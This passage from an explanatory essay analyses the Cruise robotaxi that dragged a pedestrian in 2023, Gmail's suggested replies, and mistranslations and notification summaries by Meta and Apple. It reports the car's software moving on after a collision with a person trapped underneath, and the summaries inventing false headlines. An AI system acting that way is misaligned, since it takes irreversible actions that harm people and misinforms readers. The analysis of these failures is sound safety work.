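| −0.78 | She landed 21.5 feet (6.5 m) ahead | 18.4 mph | It was tracking her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | The car began to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph | Something unidentified was in the way |
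| 0 | The front bumper hit her | 18.6 mph | A side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Slowing | Still a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | 0 | This was not an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | It set off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph | It should pull over |
| 5.8 | The wheel-speed readings disagreed | Moving | The car had a fault and should stop |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 | Nothing about a pedestrian underneath |

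The car first stopped for about a twentieth of a second. It stopped again only because her body had interfered with a wheel, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

It is debatable whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and she landed only 0.78 seconds before the impact. To avoid hitting her, the car would have had to request braking the moment she landed.

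Exponent adds that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its own timings, which leave 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's collision and the last moment when braking would have worked. Koopman argues more convincingly that the car should have treated a crash in the next lane as a warning. Exponent acknowledges that some human drivers would have braked on seeing it.

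The second movement is much less debatable. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

### The minimal risk condition

Cruise's car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a driverless vehicle that cannot or should not finish its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman warns that "minimal" is an overstatement, because the condition only has to reduce the risk of a crash, not make it as low as possible. Reducing the risk of another crash also doesn't protect someone already lying under the car.

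Cruise ranked faults in its cars by how much driving ability remained, and this determined how a car would stop. After some malfunctions, it would pull over to the side of the road, park and switch on its hazard lights. After a total loss of its main driving system, it would stop quickly in its lane.

The software had a separate procedure for collisions. It estimated how dangerous a collision was, partly from the type of object and which side of the car hit it. In this case, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact counted as less severe, so the car performed an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over.

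Pulling over is a reasonable default after many collisions. After a scrape with another car, it is unlikely that anyone is underneath, and a car stopped in a traffic lane at night could cause a second crash or may block an ambulance. Cruise had a particular reason to avoid blocking the road, because its cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews and traffic in San Francisco. But pulling over is extremely dangerous if someone is under the car, and the software had misjudged where the pedestrian was.

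### What the car needed to know

The software located an impact by checking where nearby objects had been just before it. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg. The leg pointed towards the next lane, and the software placed her at the side of the car. Exponent calls this mistaken finding of a side impact the root cause of the car's second movement.

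A map error contributed to the car's movement. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it didn't need to move to make an outermost lane stop, but the software rejected the spot because the map mislabelled the lane's edge. The car would presumably have stayed where it was if either the map or the software's estimate of the impact location had been correct. Correcting the map alone would not have been a general solution, because a car in any other lane would still have moved.

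After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so better pedestrian recognition would not have helped at this stage. The software needed to locate the woman, or at least flag that her location was unknown.

Together, several signals made a simple side impact doubtful, though any one of them might have had an innocent explanation. The car had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, then lost her just after another car hit her. Its front wheel had run over something hard enough to trigger the anti-lock brakes. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

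The choice between staying and moving resembles the earlier choice between asking first and acting without asking. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of moving if someone is there, and D the harm of blocking the lane if nobody is. Moving is better on average only if q is below D/(D + H).

Suppose that dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a quiet city street for a few minutes. The car should then move only if q is below about 0.1%. If the real probability is 1%, staying has an expected cost of 0.99 and moving has one of 10, in units of one blocked street. Pulling over would turn out well after 99 of every 100 such collisions and would still be the wrong default. (These figures are illustrative, and there is no agreed way to set H.)

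Whether the car should pull over depends on the road and the collision. In a fast motorway lane, where staying put might be 100 times as dangerous as on the quiet street, the threshold rises to about 9%. After a bump between two cars with no pedestrian nearby, q may be low enough to justify pulling over even in a city. Cruise was right to make the response depend on the type of collision, but its software seems to have treated its best guess about the type as certain.

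*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited for remote confirmation after the crash, and that a safety driver in the car might also have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote-assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood".

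If a car has to wait for a person's answer before moving, that person needs to see the right footage. The first clip that the Cruise car sent to Arizona lasted three seconds and showed only the collision, whereas the useful view was the live picture from the side camera. Somebody also has to be available to answer. If nobody is, the car should stay where it is, much as OpenClaw now refuses a command when it can't reach its user.

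If the car had stayed put, people who could see the pedestrian could have decided what to do next, though she would still have been trapped until firefighters lifted the car. It is uncertain how much the dragging added to her injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said the cars tended to pull over after certain collisions when they should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise stated that a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that closed the investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator.

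That claim covers only one crash, so it is a weak test of the new default. A stronger test would replay the data from every collision Cruise had recorded and count how often the car moved when someone might have been underneath and how often it blocked a road it should have cleared. A car that never moves after a collision would avoid the first error, but it might cause other crashes.

### What Cruise told the regulators

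Nothing could undo the pedestrian's injuries, but other people could still be protected. The same software was running in hundreds of cars. To judge whether to take those cars off the road, regulators needed to know that this one had moved after the crash.

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had been in meetings or received messages about the dragging. The staff who briefed regulators that day planned to play a 45-second video and, Quinn Emanuel found, let it "speak for itself". In the meeting with NHTSA, the part showing the dragging didn't play because of technical problems, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

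That afternoon a paralegal who had not heard about the dragging filed the written report that NHTSA required within a day. The rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but the report left out the second movement. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but a week later it reported no updates in its follow-up report. On 3 November, after GM had pressed for the change, Cruise mentioned for the first time in one of these reports that the car had pulled her forward.

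San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials learned much more from the same video. It played properly in their meeting, and they had Cruise replay it up to six times. They asked whether the car had stopped and then driven on. The DMV maintained that Cruise had not shown it the full video, and Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain what the DMV had seen. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Within days, more than three weeks after the crash, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city.

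In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel reported that the evidence so far did not show any intent to mislead regulators. It had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Later that year Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Cruise's own summary presented the law firm's finding as one about the spoken briefings, while the admission concerned the written report. The admission makes it hard to attribute the whole episode to a bad internet connection.

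The penalties were mostly for poor reporting:

| Authority | Outcome for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| NHTSA | A $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | A $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |
| California Public Utilities Commission | An offer from Cruise to pay $75,000, made in January 2024 |

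Prosecutors could revive the criminal charge if Cruise broke the terms of the deferred prosecution agreement. NHTSA's order also required a plan for better crash reports, and Cruise corrected its reports on four other crashes. Cruise cut its workforce by 24%, and its chief executive left. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason the business ended. When NHTSA closed its investigation the next month, none of Cruise's driverless software was in use on public roads.

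### Rules after a collision in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes of driverless vehicles. The extra time may help a company establish the facts, but lack of time doesn't explain Cruise's omission, because Cruise repeated it a week later. A more specific form might work better. If the form had included a question about whether the vehicle moved again after first stopping, the paralegal would have had to find out.

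California tightened its rules for driverless cars in July 2026, when Assembly Bill 1777 took effect. Police can now issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Companies must also provide an emergency phone line and a way for crews at the scene to speak to a remote operator through the car.

A firefighter could use that link to make sure a car stays still, but only after arriving, and Cruise's car set off again in a twentieth of a second. In those first moments, what the car does depends on the default the company has chosen, which neither the reporting rule nor the phone line determines. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such details private, as Cruise's redactions show. A regulator could ask them to state when and on what evidence a car may move after hitting a person, and what it does if no remote operator answers.

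### Fewer injuries per mile

Driverless cars may injure fewer people than human drivers even if they occasionally make mistakes no attentive driver would make. Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA later counted five collisions with pedestrians in Cruise's data, three of which caused injuries, but did not give their dates. Either way, five million miles is too few to say much about serious injuries.

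There is much better evidence for Waymo, another robotaxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes with a reported pedestrian injury and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

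Waymo's own researchers did the study, but they used crash reports that the company had to file with NHTSA and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. Matching by place and road type makes the comparison fairer than using a national average. The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in the areas where they drive. It provides little evidence about Cruise, which used different software, and its accuracy depends on companies reporting their crashes fully.

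An average like this can also leave out the harm entirely. A count of crashes that injured pedestrians includes the San Francisco collision once, whether or not the car dragged the pedestrian. If Cruise had changed the default a month earlier, she would not have been dragged, but the injury rate would have been the same.

A measure of severe injuries might detect the difference, but such events are rare. Even if a fleet drove 56.7 million miles without dragging anyone, the true rate could be as high as one case per 19 million miles, at the 95% confidence level. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should give the overall injury rate a lot of weight. But to find out whether a particular injury was preventable, investigators have to compare the same car in the same crash under two defaults. Cruise made that comparison in its recall and said that the car would not have moved with the new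 software.

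## Suggested replies in Gmail

Cruise's car set off again before anyone could intervene, whereas Gmail does nothing with a suggested reply until the user taps it. The harm from many bad messages is therefore the sender's own doing. But the list of suggestions also affects what people send, and an unwelcome suggestion can upset the user who reads it.

### How Smart Reply chose three replies

Google launched Smart Reply in November 2015 in Inbox by Gmail, one of its email apps. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the feature's four main parts and shows the replies it produced for the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?"

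The first part is a trigger, a small neural network that estimates how likely the user is to answer the email from a phone. Its inputs are the words of the email and signals such as whether the user has replied to this sender before. Newsletters and automatic notices usually get no suggestions. The system offered replies to about 11% of messages.

If the email passes the trigger, a larger model scores possible replies. The score is the probability of the reply r given the original message o, which the model builds up word by word:

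P(r | o) = P(r₁ | o) × P(r₂ | o, r₁) × P(r₃ | o, r₁, r₂) × …

The highest-scoring replies to the meeting email were near-duplicates such as "Yes, I'll be there", "Yes, I will be there" and "I'll be there".

The model can choose only from a fixed set of replies. To build the set, Google took a few million of the most common sentences in anonymised emails and used software to group them by intent, such as thanking or declining. Human raters then checked whether each reply belonged in its group, but this check didn't cover whether the reply might offend someone.

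Finally, the system varies the suggestions by dropping any reply with the same intent as a higher-scoring one. If the top two then include a yes and none of the top three is a no, it searches the negative replies separately and puts the best one in third place. The user sees "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The first two seem to have the same intent, but the software had evidently put them in different groups. Without these steps, someone who wanted to decline might have seen three acceptances.

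By 2016 Smart Reply was helping to write 10% of mobile replies in the Inbox app, according to Kannan and colleagues. Later papers sometimes overstate this figure. *I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021) cites Kannan and colleagues for an estimate of 10% of all emails.

### Why "I love you" kept appearing

An early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015). Its developers had trained the model to find likely replies, and people write "I love you" so often that it was a safe guess whenever an email contained few clues about the right reply. Business Insider reports that the software also kept suggesting "Sent from my iPhone", the phone's default email signature.

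The fixed set did not solve this problem. Kannan and colleagues even list "i love you" among the groups they started from, and it is a perfectly good reply to some emails. The solution was to compare how likely a reply is after this particular email with how likely it is in general. Suppose the email asks for an invoice (the figures are illustrative):

| Reply | Probability after this email | Probability after any email | Ratio |
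|---|---|---|---|
| "Sounds good" | 3% | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| "I love you" | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| "I'll send it today" | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |

Ranking by probability alone puts "I love you" second and the useful reply last, while ranking by the ratio puts the useful reply first by a wide margin. A full division could overcorrect, because a very rare and strange reply can also have a high ratio. Kannan and colleagues describe their correction as "light".

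Google found the problem while testing the feature on its own employees. The launch announcement, *Computer, respond to this email* (also the title of the research post), says employees' feedback made the suggestions suitable for work.

### From a fixed set to free text

Later versions used a different scoring model but kept the fixed set of permitted replies. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a system that also still had a trigger and a rule requiring both positive and negative options.

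Smart Compose, which Google added to Gmail in May 2018, suggests how to finish a sentence while the user is typing. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) explains that a large neural language model generates these suggestions in real time, so nobody can review them all beforehand. Smart Reply produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day in 2016, which one person could read in about 36 hours at ten seconds each. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and although most are nonsense, far too many remain for anyone to read.

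Google therefore had to block bad output instead of approving good output. In January 2018, one of its researchers typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" The team tried several workarounds, but none removed the gender bias satisfactorily. It then stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns, according to *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’ from its new AI*, a Reuters report published by Global News in November 2018. Google told Mashable that the block was already in place when Smart Compose launched (*Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*). Google also removed these pronouns from Smart Reply's set of responses.

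The ban on gendered pronouns affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have made a suggestion, so it barely limited the feature. But it works only because "him" and "her" are easy to list. Google also blocks swear words, racial slurs and mentions of tragic events, and these bans cover only what somebody thought of in advance. A fixed set of replies is safer because a reply that nobody thought of doesn't appear.

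Neither method checks whether a reply suits the email. "That's great news" would pass any review, but it is a terrible answer to news of a death. Free text may have an advantage here. *EnronSR*, a set of test emails with human and AI-generated replies, compares newer language models with Google's Smart Reply and reports that the language models could match people more closely, including in deciding when to offer a reply. A model that understands the email better makes fewer unsuitable suggestions, but when it writes free text, there is no limit on how bad the worst suggestion can be.

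### What the user still has to do

Sentence completions and short replies are still the two main kinds of writing suggestion in email, according to *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), which gives Smart Compose and Smart Reply as the standard examples. With Smart Reply, the user taps a suggestion to open it as a draft, can edit it, and then taps send. In 2021, Robertson and colleagues described the same two steps for email in general. A Smart Compose suggestion becomes part of a draft that the user still has to send. Google could remove one of these steps in any update.

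Chat apps often skip the draft and send a suggested reply as soon as the user taps it, so people who use both chat and email can easily confuse the two. Some of the people Robertson and colleagues interviewed wrongly believed that tapping a suggestion in email would send it, and one worried that "it might be an irreversible action". Another had not known whether the reply would go to one person or to everyone on the email.

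*Content-Driven Local Response* cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which suggestions of whole emails turned users into editors and helped them finish faster. With sentence suggestions, people felt more in control and wrote more original content. An editor has to notice mistakes in text that already looks finished, which is probably harder than noticing a wrong word in one's own writing.

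### Which replies people object to

Robertson and colleagues interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company about suggested replies they had found awkward or could imagine going wrong. They then wrote 132 pairs of emails and replies, covering seven kinds of problem. In one pair, the sender writes that the doctor found them in good health, and the reply is "That's too bad". About 84% of the replies were ones a large email provider was using in April 2019, some with small edits.

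The team showed each pair in 12 versions, each with one of six possible senders (such as a supervisor, a friend or a parent) and with or without a greeting and closing. Six people rated each version, giving 9,504 ratings from 259 judges.

The judges considered replies with the wrong emotional tone the least appropriate, worse than rude ones. The relationship with the recipient made only a small difference. The judges would have sent 35.6% of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent. The greeting made almost no difference. When they edited a reply, they were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them, and they often added "thanks" or "sorry".

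These percentages show that ordinary replies can become offensive when paired with the wrong email. They don't measure how often Gmail or Outlook makes bad suggestions, because the researchers deliberately chose problematic pairs. Ratings alone can also miss concerns. Replies that assumed someone's gender scored fairly well, yet the judges expressed concern about the assumption in more than 80 explanations.

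Some problems only become apparent later. In an example from Robertson and colleagues, a boss asks whether someone could work at the weekend and the system suggests "Yes, absolutely". The reply is polite and positive, but anyone who taps it has agreed to work that weekend.

### How suggestions change a conversation

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues studied real conversations in a chat app they had built. In the first experiment, 219 pairs of online workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk discussed how the site should handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly decided whether each person would see suggestions from Google's reply software, independently of what their partner saw. Nobody knew whether their partner had the suggestions.

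Suggested replies made up 14.3% of messages on average, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages a minute. Afterwards, the more participants suspected their partner of using suggestions, the less cooperative, less friendly and more dominant they rated that partner. But their suspicions were not very accurate. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use explained about 5% of the variation in suspicion. The suspicion may also have resulted from the dislike, since someone who found a partner curt could have concluded that the partner was using suggestions.

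Actual use of the suggestions had the opposite effect: more use made the partner seem more cooperative and friendlier. The researchers estimated this by comparing people whose partners were randomly assigned to have suggestions with people whose partners were not, and adjusting for how much the partners used them. This method assumes that having suggestions affects the other person only through the suggestions that are sent. That may not be quite right, because people can also copy a suggestion by hand, as one of Robertson and colleagues' interviewees did.

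In the second experiment, each of 291 pairs received either Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with either positive suggestions or Google's. The differences almost disappeared when the researchers left out the suggested messages, which suggests that they came from the suggestions people tapped and that people's own writing hardly changed. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) summarises a similar result from an earlier study by Mieczkowski and colleagues, in which the suggestions were unusually positive but the messages people wrote themselves were not.

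Suggestions seem mildly helpful on average in short, practical chats between strangers. The experiments provide little evidence about a message to a grieving friend, where a mistake would matter more.

### Whether the harm is the sender's own

The sender's decision is a safeguard because the sender has information the model lacks, such as that the recipient's father has just died, and can ignore all three suggestions. Robertson and colleagues' judges changed 70% of the replies they saw. An email feature that sent the model's top suggestion without asking would lack this safeguard.

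However, the judges were paid to look for problems, while someone answering email at a bus stop may choose a reply quickly. There is some indirect evidence of this, since 45% of the suggestions people used in Inbox came from the first position and 20% from the third. But the first suggestion is also supposed to be the best, so haste may explain only part of the difference. Neither Kannan and colleagues nor Robertson and colleagues measured how often people send a suggestion they later regret.

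The second experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues is a stronger objection to holding only the sender responsible for a message's tone. Participants could ignore the suggestions and type their own replies, yet those who received negative suggestions had more negative conversations. The sender is responsible for choosing a reply, but the company is also responsible for the replies it offers, especially when it knows that many people will tap one without much thought.

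Recipients may also divide the blame between the sender and the AI. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes an experiment in which people whose conversations had gone badly tended to blame the AI. That may protect a friendship after a clumsy message, but it also means a careless sender gets less blame than they deserve.

A suggested reply can also hurt the person who sees it, even if they don't send it. Someone who has just read that a friend has died may see a cheerful reply suggested below the message. Kannan and colleagues write that showing suggestions slightly too often may be worthwhile, because the cost of an unused suggestion is "quite low". That is reasonable for a newsletter, where an unused suggestion is merely useless, but not for news of a death, where it can hurt the reader.

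Suppose the system processes 300 million messages a day and offers replies to 11% of them, or 33 million. If one in 100,000 of those emails gets a hurtful suggestion, 330 people a day may see one. If users reject 99% of these suggestions, about three recipients a day get a hurtful message, but all 330 users have still seen the suggestion, and a second tap or a delay before sending wouldn't prevent that.

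Only the trigger in Smart Reply could protect these users. Kannan and colleagues intended it to exclude sensitive topics, but they trained it to predict whether the user would reply from a phone. People often answer news of a death quickly and briefly, so the trigger could give such an email a high score and show suggestions. A separate check for illness and bereavement would be safer. Many false positives would be acceptable, because each one would only require the user to type a short reply.

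## Translation, transcription and summaries that change a person's message

Machine translation, voicemail transcription and notification summaries alter a message after its author has finished with it, and the recipient reads the result under the author's name. By contrast, the sender sees a suggested reply in Gmail before it goes out. In each of the cases below, the original message survived, and the harm came from what people believed or did after reading the altered version.

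### "Good morning" in Arabic, October 2017

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. He captioned it "good morning" in colloquial Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*.

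It is unclear how the Israeli police learned of the post. Citing the newspaper Haaretz, Magid (2017) writes in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that the officers relied solely on Facebook's translation and that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The bulldozer made them more suspicious, because attackers had used such vehicles before. They arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and realised their mistake only while interrogating him. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) cites Haaretz's report that he spent a few hours in custody. This may be consistent with a police spokeswoman's statement that officers "immediately released" him once the suspicions proved false.

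An Arabic speaker could have ended the episode in a minute by checking the translation at any point before the arrest. The photo could not replace that check, because a construction worker is about as likely to post a picture of a bulldozer with a greeting as with a threat.

Facebook never explained the error in detail. Magid reports that one letter separates the greeting from "hurt them". Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, read the caption in the screenshot as a verb meaning roughly "may He make them spend the morning", short for a common blessing. Some thought the software had dropped a letter, which gives a word that can mean "hurt". Others suggested it had swapped a letter to get "slaughter them", or had picked a rare dictionary sense, "to attack by morning". The dropped letter fits the English output best, but nobody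 outside Facebook could confirm it.

Facebook apologised to the man and his family for the "disruption" and said it had taken steps to address this particular issue. Instagram, which has the same owner, later apologised for a similar error, described in 404 Media's *Instagram ‘Sincerely Apologizes’ For Inserting ‘Terrorist’ Into Palestinian Bio Translations*. It had translated profiles that contained "Palestinian" and an Arabic phrase for "praise be to God" as a statement about "Palestinian terrorists".

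### A chief minister declared dead, July 2025

On 15 July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted condolences in Kannada for the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed English readers a translation that began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." A second sentence described somebody viewing her body and paying last respects. Orie's *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death* places the error on Instagram, while NDTV's *Meta Apologises After Facebook's Auto-Translation Declared Siddaramaiah Dead* places it on Facebook.

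The garbled text suggests that the translation roughly kept Kannada's word order, which puts a description such as "who passed away yesterday" before the noun it describes. In English, that order attached the death to the name in front of it. The software also seems to have treated the full stop after the initial "B." as the end of a sentence. Meta said only that its translation model had made an error, according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025).

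No report describes anyone acting on the false news, and a living politician with a large following can easily refute it. His office worried more about official announcements in general, because it considered Meta's translations from Kannada "frequently inaccurate". It asked Meta to suspend the translations until they improved and to work with Kannada experts.

Meta apologised on the Thursday and said it had fixed the issue. *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* reports that when the BBC checked on the Friday, the English text no longer said the chief minister had died, but it wrongly said the dead actress had paid "his last respects". Meta did not say whether it would suspend the feature.

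### A car dealer's invitation, March 2025

Louise Littlejohn, 66, from Dunfermline, Scotland, received a voicemail from a Land Rover garage inviting her to an event. Her iPhone transcribed the message as asking whether she had "been able to have sex" and calling her a "piece of" something the BBC replaced with asterisks. The BBC's *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail* prints the transcript beside the real words. BBC reporters listened to the recording and confirmed that it was an ordinary business call.

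The BBC thinks "sex" may have been "sixth", from the date of the event. The insult appears just before "give me a call", in place of the man's words "feel free to". Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology at the University of Edinburgh, blamed the phone line, background noise and a caller who sounded as if he were reading from a script. The caller's Scottish accent may also have contributed. Bell thought the bigger question was why the software would output that kind of content at all, and he would have expected a public product to have safeguards against it.

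The harm was slight. Littlejohn was shocked and suspected a scam, then recognised the area code and found the message funny. The garage was worse off because it was, in her words, "leaving insulting messages without even being aware of it". Apple declined to comment, and the BBC does not report any correction.

She noticed the error because it was absurd. If the software had instead changed "sixth" to "sixteenth", she would probably have believed it and arrived after the event was over.

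### Apple's false headlines, December 2024 and January 2025

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, condenses several notifications from an app into one. In the week it launched in the UK in December 2024, some BBC News readers received a summary falsely saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. The BBC also described a screenshot from November, which it could not verify, in which a summary of New York Times alerts read "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister.

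The "arrested" error came from shortening, because dropping one word turns "arrest warrant" into "arrest". The same thing happened in January, when the feature summarised the darts player Luke Littler's semi-final win as a world championship win before he had played the final. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes another summary from the same day that was further from its source, in which "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was apparently about a Brazilian player, João Lucas Reis da Silva.

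False statements about a person's sexuality or suicide can hurt that person, and they also damage the publisher whose logo appeared beside them. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond to the December complaint until January, when it promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. After more criticism, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard that no summarising model can meet.

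Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, and 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that they returned in the released version. Users now choose which categories of app to summarise, and news summaries appear in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). A reader of that article asked why anyone would summarise a notification that is already a summary. The question is fair, because errors are harder to justify when a feature saves the user little effort.

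Apple said it had improved the summaries, but independent evidence is limited. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gave Apple's model 900 ambiguous social scenarios, and in 15% of them the summary made an association that the text did not support. Of those associations, 72% followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of the size made unsupported associations in 6% of scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the testers wrote the scenarios to be ambiguous and ran the model through Apple's interface for app developers, so the 15% is not an error rate for everyday notifications. The results do show that the model tends to fill gaps with guesses, which Apple's labels don't prevent.

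### Why the author does not find out

Siddaramaiah sees his own post in the Kannada he wrote. Meta shows the translation only to other people, depending on their settings, and he complained that authors can't turn it off in their readers' feeds. The garage employee also heard only the polite message he left. Neither had a chance to correct the text, and neither would have learned of the error unless a recipient had told them.

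Each phone summarises whichever alerts have arrived on it, so the BBC thinks most people's summaries are probably unique. This also makes mistakes harder for news publishers to catch. An editor who tested every headline on an office iPhone could still miss a mistake that appears only when the darts story arrives alongside two others.

The recipient is also unlikely to notice and report the error, because a person who could spot a bad translation usually wouldn't need one. In the 2017 screenshot, Facebook had put a link for rating the translation under the caption, but an officer who knew no Arabic could have rated only how well it read. The known cases are therefore mostly those that were absurd or that involved someone prominent enough to be heard. There could be many other errors that produced a plausible message and that neither the sender nor the recipient has noticed.

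### Why a correction misses the first readers

A corrected translation doesn't reach people who have already read the old one and moved on. As an illustration, suppose 10,000 people read a translated post, 7,000 of them in the two days before the company corrects it. If the author also posts a clarification and 30% of those early readers see it, 4,900 people still have the wrong version. Some of them will have repeated it to people whom neither the company nor the author can identify.

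If Meta kept a record of which accounts had loaded the faulty translation, it could send each of them a notice. There is no report that it did so. A news publisher could send a correction, but it would arrive as another notification, which the phone might summarise together with the rest.

A correction the next day would not have helped the construction worker, because the police had already arrested him by then. When someone may act on a message within hours, the safeguard has to work before they read it.

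### Showing the original and labelling the output

The simplest safeguard is to give the recipient access to the original message. This works well when the recipient can understand the original. Littlejohn could play the recording, and an iPhone user can open the alerts behind a summary. It works badly for translation, because "See original" takes most readers to text they can't read. The post the police were looking at included the original Arabic caption, but that didn't prevent the misunderstanding.

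Automated translations and summaries need a conspicuous label so that readers know who produced the words. Siddaramaiah's office complained that many people may not realise they are reading an automated translation. Apple's grouped summaries already carried a special icon in December 2024, but they still looked like the BBC's own headlines. Apple's later wording is much clearer.

Even a clear label does not show which outputs are wrong. AppleInsider reports that when users turn on news summaries, red text warns them that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." To follow this advice, users would have to open every alert, so the summaries would save them no time.

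In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 452 people in a public museum. They found that people who did not know both languages often relied too much on machine translation because they had no way to evaluate it and no alternative. Experiencing the consequences of an error could make them reconsider, but by then the error may already have caused serious harm, such as an arrest.

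People can also draw the wrong conclusions from their own tests of a translation tool. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) examines reactions to the translation feature in Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. Users gave it codes and strings of symbols and took its successes as proof of advanced performance. But success at decoding a puzzle is weak evidence that the feature will translate a condolence message correctly.

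### Estimating quality before anyone reads it

Quality estimation uses a second model to assess a translation against its source text, without a correct translation for comparison. A platform can use the result to warn readers or withhold the translation.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested whether such information helps people who can't judge for themselves. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing Covid-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant saw 20 sentences with Spanish translations, half of them safe to share and half not, according to bilingual annotators. They first decided without help, then decided again with one of four kinds of feedback:

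- coloured highlights on words that a quality-estimation model considered wrong
- a short assessment by a language model
- a backtranslation, meaning the Spanish translated back into English by machine
- a table of questions about the text, answered once from the original English and once from the backtranslation

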